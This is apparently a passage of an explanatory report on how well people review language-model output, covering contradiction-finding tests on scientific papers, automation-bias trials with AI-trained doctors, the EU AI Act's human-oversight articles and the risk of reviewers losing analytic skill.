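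| Model | Evaluator's 13 contradictions found in full papers | Same 13 found in isolated sections | New contradictions found in full papers | False or misread contradictions in full papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | No result | 3 | 1 |

Given full papers, GPT-5 found six real contradictions, only one of which was on the evaluator's list. Given only the sections containing the 13 known contradictions, the models found most of them, plus six the evaluator had missed. The evaluator therefore found at most 13 of 19, or 68%.

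The length of the papers may explain the models' poor results, as the researchers argue, but the tests also differed in two other ways. Models given isolated sections didn't have to work out where to look, and in the full-paper test, contradictions were only one topic in a questionnaire of more than 70 questions. A team could get some of the benefit of isolated sections by giving a model two related sections at a time, such as the methods and the results table, and asking only about contradictions.

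Combining the evaluator's findings with the models' would have caught far more than either alone, provided someone removed the false reports. But the evaluator never saw the models' findings, so the study doesn't measure how well a person reviews a model's work. It also tested only one evaluator at finding contradictions, while the seven subject specialists answered other questions. Few other recent studies have compared people and models on documents of this length.

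### Knowing what a study can show

Training in research methods helps a reviewer catch claims that draw too broad a conclusion from correct facts. Peters and Chin-Yee studied 4,900 summaries and found that models tended to exaggerate and overgeneralise (cited in Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026, *LLM or Human?*).

A reader can miss an ungrounded claim. Suppose a trial at one clinic followed 62 adults with insomnia. Those who used a particular sleep app for six weeks reported falling asleep 11 minutes sooner, on average, than those on a waiting list. A model writes, "Sleep apps help people with insomnia fall asleep faster."

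A reader without research training checks that the paper mentions the app, insomnia and the 11 minutes, and approves the sentence. A trained reader notices that the sentence generalizes from one app to "sleep apps" and from patients at one clinic to "people with insomnia". The waiting list is also a problem, because the people using the app knew they were getting help and reported their own sleep times, so their expectations could explain some of the 11 minutes. Comparing the sentence with the paper won't reveal this, because the paper may contain the same conclusion. The reader has to know why researchers compare a treatment with a convincing substitute.

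People seem to find hasty generalisations and false dilemmas persuasive. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated both as more logical than several other fallacies, such as slippery slopes.

Models can make the same mistake while reporting the evidence accurately. One paper in the cancer comparison related changes in mouse populations to breast cancer rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash said it met 8 and 10, respectively, of the 10 criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The researchers concluded that the models had understood the paper but reasoned badly from it. A higher cancer rate where there are more mice doesn't show that the people with cancer were exposed to the virus, or that the virus caused their cancer. A reviewer who checked only the population figures and cancer rates would have found no error.

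Interview researchers often choose participants for variety, so a theme raised by 30 of 40 tenants doesn't mean that 75% of all tenants share it. A reviewer who knows how the researchers chose the tenants can correct "most tenants feel" to "most of the tenants we interviewed said", which other readers may take for a minor change of style.

### Doctors trained to use AI

Knowing how language models fail should make reviewers more careful. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

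Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, now an old model. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the use of evidence and the proposed next steps.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
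|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice. The scores also average cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both got sound advice, they differed by about 28 points per case on the other three.

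The trial shows that trained doctors can still follow wrong advice, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. No group worked without advice, so the 14-point difference may include the benefit the first group got from the original recommendations as well as the harm from bad advice.

Judging a diagnosis also differs from checking a text against its source. A doctor has to use medical knowledge to infer the disease from the symptoms in the case description, while a reviewer who doubts a quotation can check it against the transcript. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify independently. The trial is therefore a better guide to how reviewers handle bad inferences than to how they handle invented quotations. Even for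 inferences, it is an imperfect comparison, because the doctors had to produce their own diagnosis and could ignore the advice.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

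The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic lights. I think the lights probably had more effect, since a doctor can't use an average accuracy to work out which cases to doubt.

 

The other models may also have caught these errors easily because the researchers had planted them.

Experience with models can also teach people to recognise AI-written text, which is a different skill from spotting unsupported claims. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that five frequent users recognised 92.7% of AI-written articles and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of human ones. Four people with little such experience did about as well as chance. The frequent users relied partly on words that models overuse, which can show who wrote a sentence but not whether its source supports it. Akpinar's 69 participants, who had backgrounds in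 computing or statistics, couldn't reliably tell which research abstracts a model had written, but their beliefs about who had written an abstract affected how they rated it.

The most useful thing for a reviewer to know about models is probably a short list of specific errors, with a check for each. The NASA experts used a checklist like this, and it prompted them to look at citation details they had mostly ignored.

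### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this knowledge a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

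Neither requirement applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review says these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices and machinery, Leaseurope confirms the date is 2 August 2028.

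Most ordinary analytic work falls outside both articles. Coding research interviews, grouping consultation responses into themes and drafting a consulting report are not high-risk uses in themselves. The purpose matters more than the technique. For example, the rules would normally cover an employer that used a model to score job applicants' interviews, but not a university that used one to find themes in interviews about working life.

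Even where the articles apply, organisations decide what competence is necessary. Article 14 is most specific about understanding the system, and the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training in that. An organisation that wanted reviewers to catch bad interpretations would also have to choose people who know the subject and give them time to read the source. Knowing the field allowed an outside reader to find the false references in the Deloitte report.

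### Can reviewers lose the skill to judge?

People learn to interpret interviews by practising, so someone who only reviews a model's interpretations may gradually get worse at interpreting. Researchers have raised this worry mostly in medicine. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review suggesting that reliance on AI could slowly reduce doctors' opportunities to practise diagnosis. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports similar warnings about trainees, drawn from opinion pieces and surveys.

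These are reasons for concern, but they don't measure a loss of skill. Measuring that would require testing the same people's unaided work before and after a long period of reviewing, ideally alongside colleagues who kept doing the analysis themselves. Nobody seems to have done this with people who review models' readings of interviews or documents. The experiments on wrong advice don't show whether skill declines, because they measure what people do while the advice is in front of them.

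A reviewer who never reads the interviews doesn't become familiar with them. Experienced analysts would still bring their knowledge of the subject and of research methods to the next project, at least for a while. New analysts may have more to lose. The radiology residents who were misled by wrong estimates were the early-stage ones, who hadn't yet done the rotation in which residents practise reading breast images. If a research team gave all its first-pass coding to a model, its junior members would miss the equivalent practice.

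A team can guard against this and measure it at the same time. If it already labels a random sample before seeing the model's labels, it can rotate that work so that every reviewer regularly analyses some transcripts unaided. An experienced analyst can then compare the labels each person made over a year or two, without seeing the dates.
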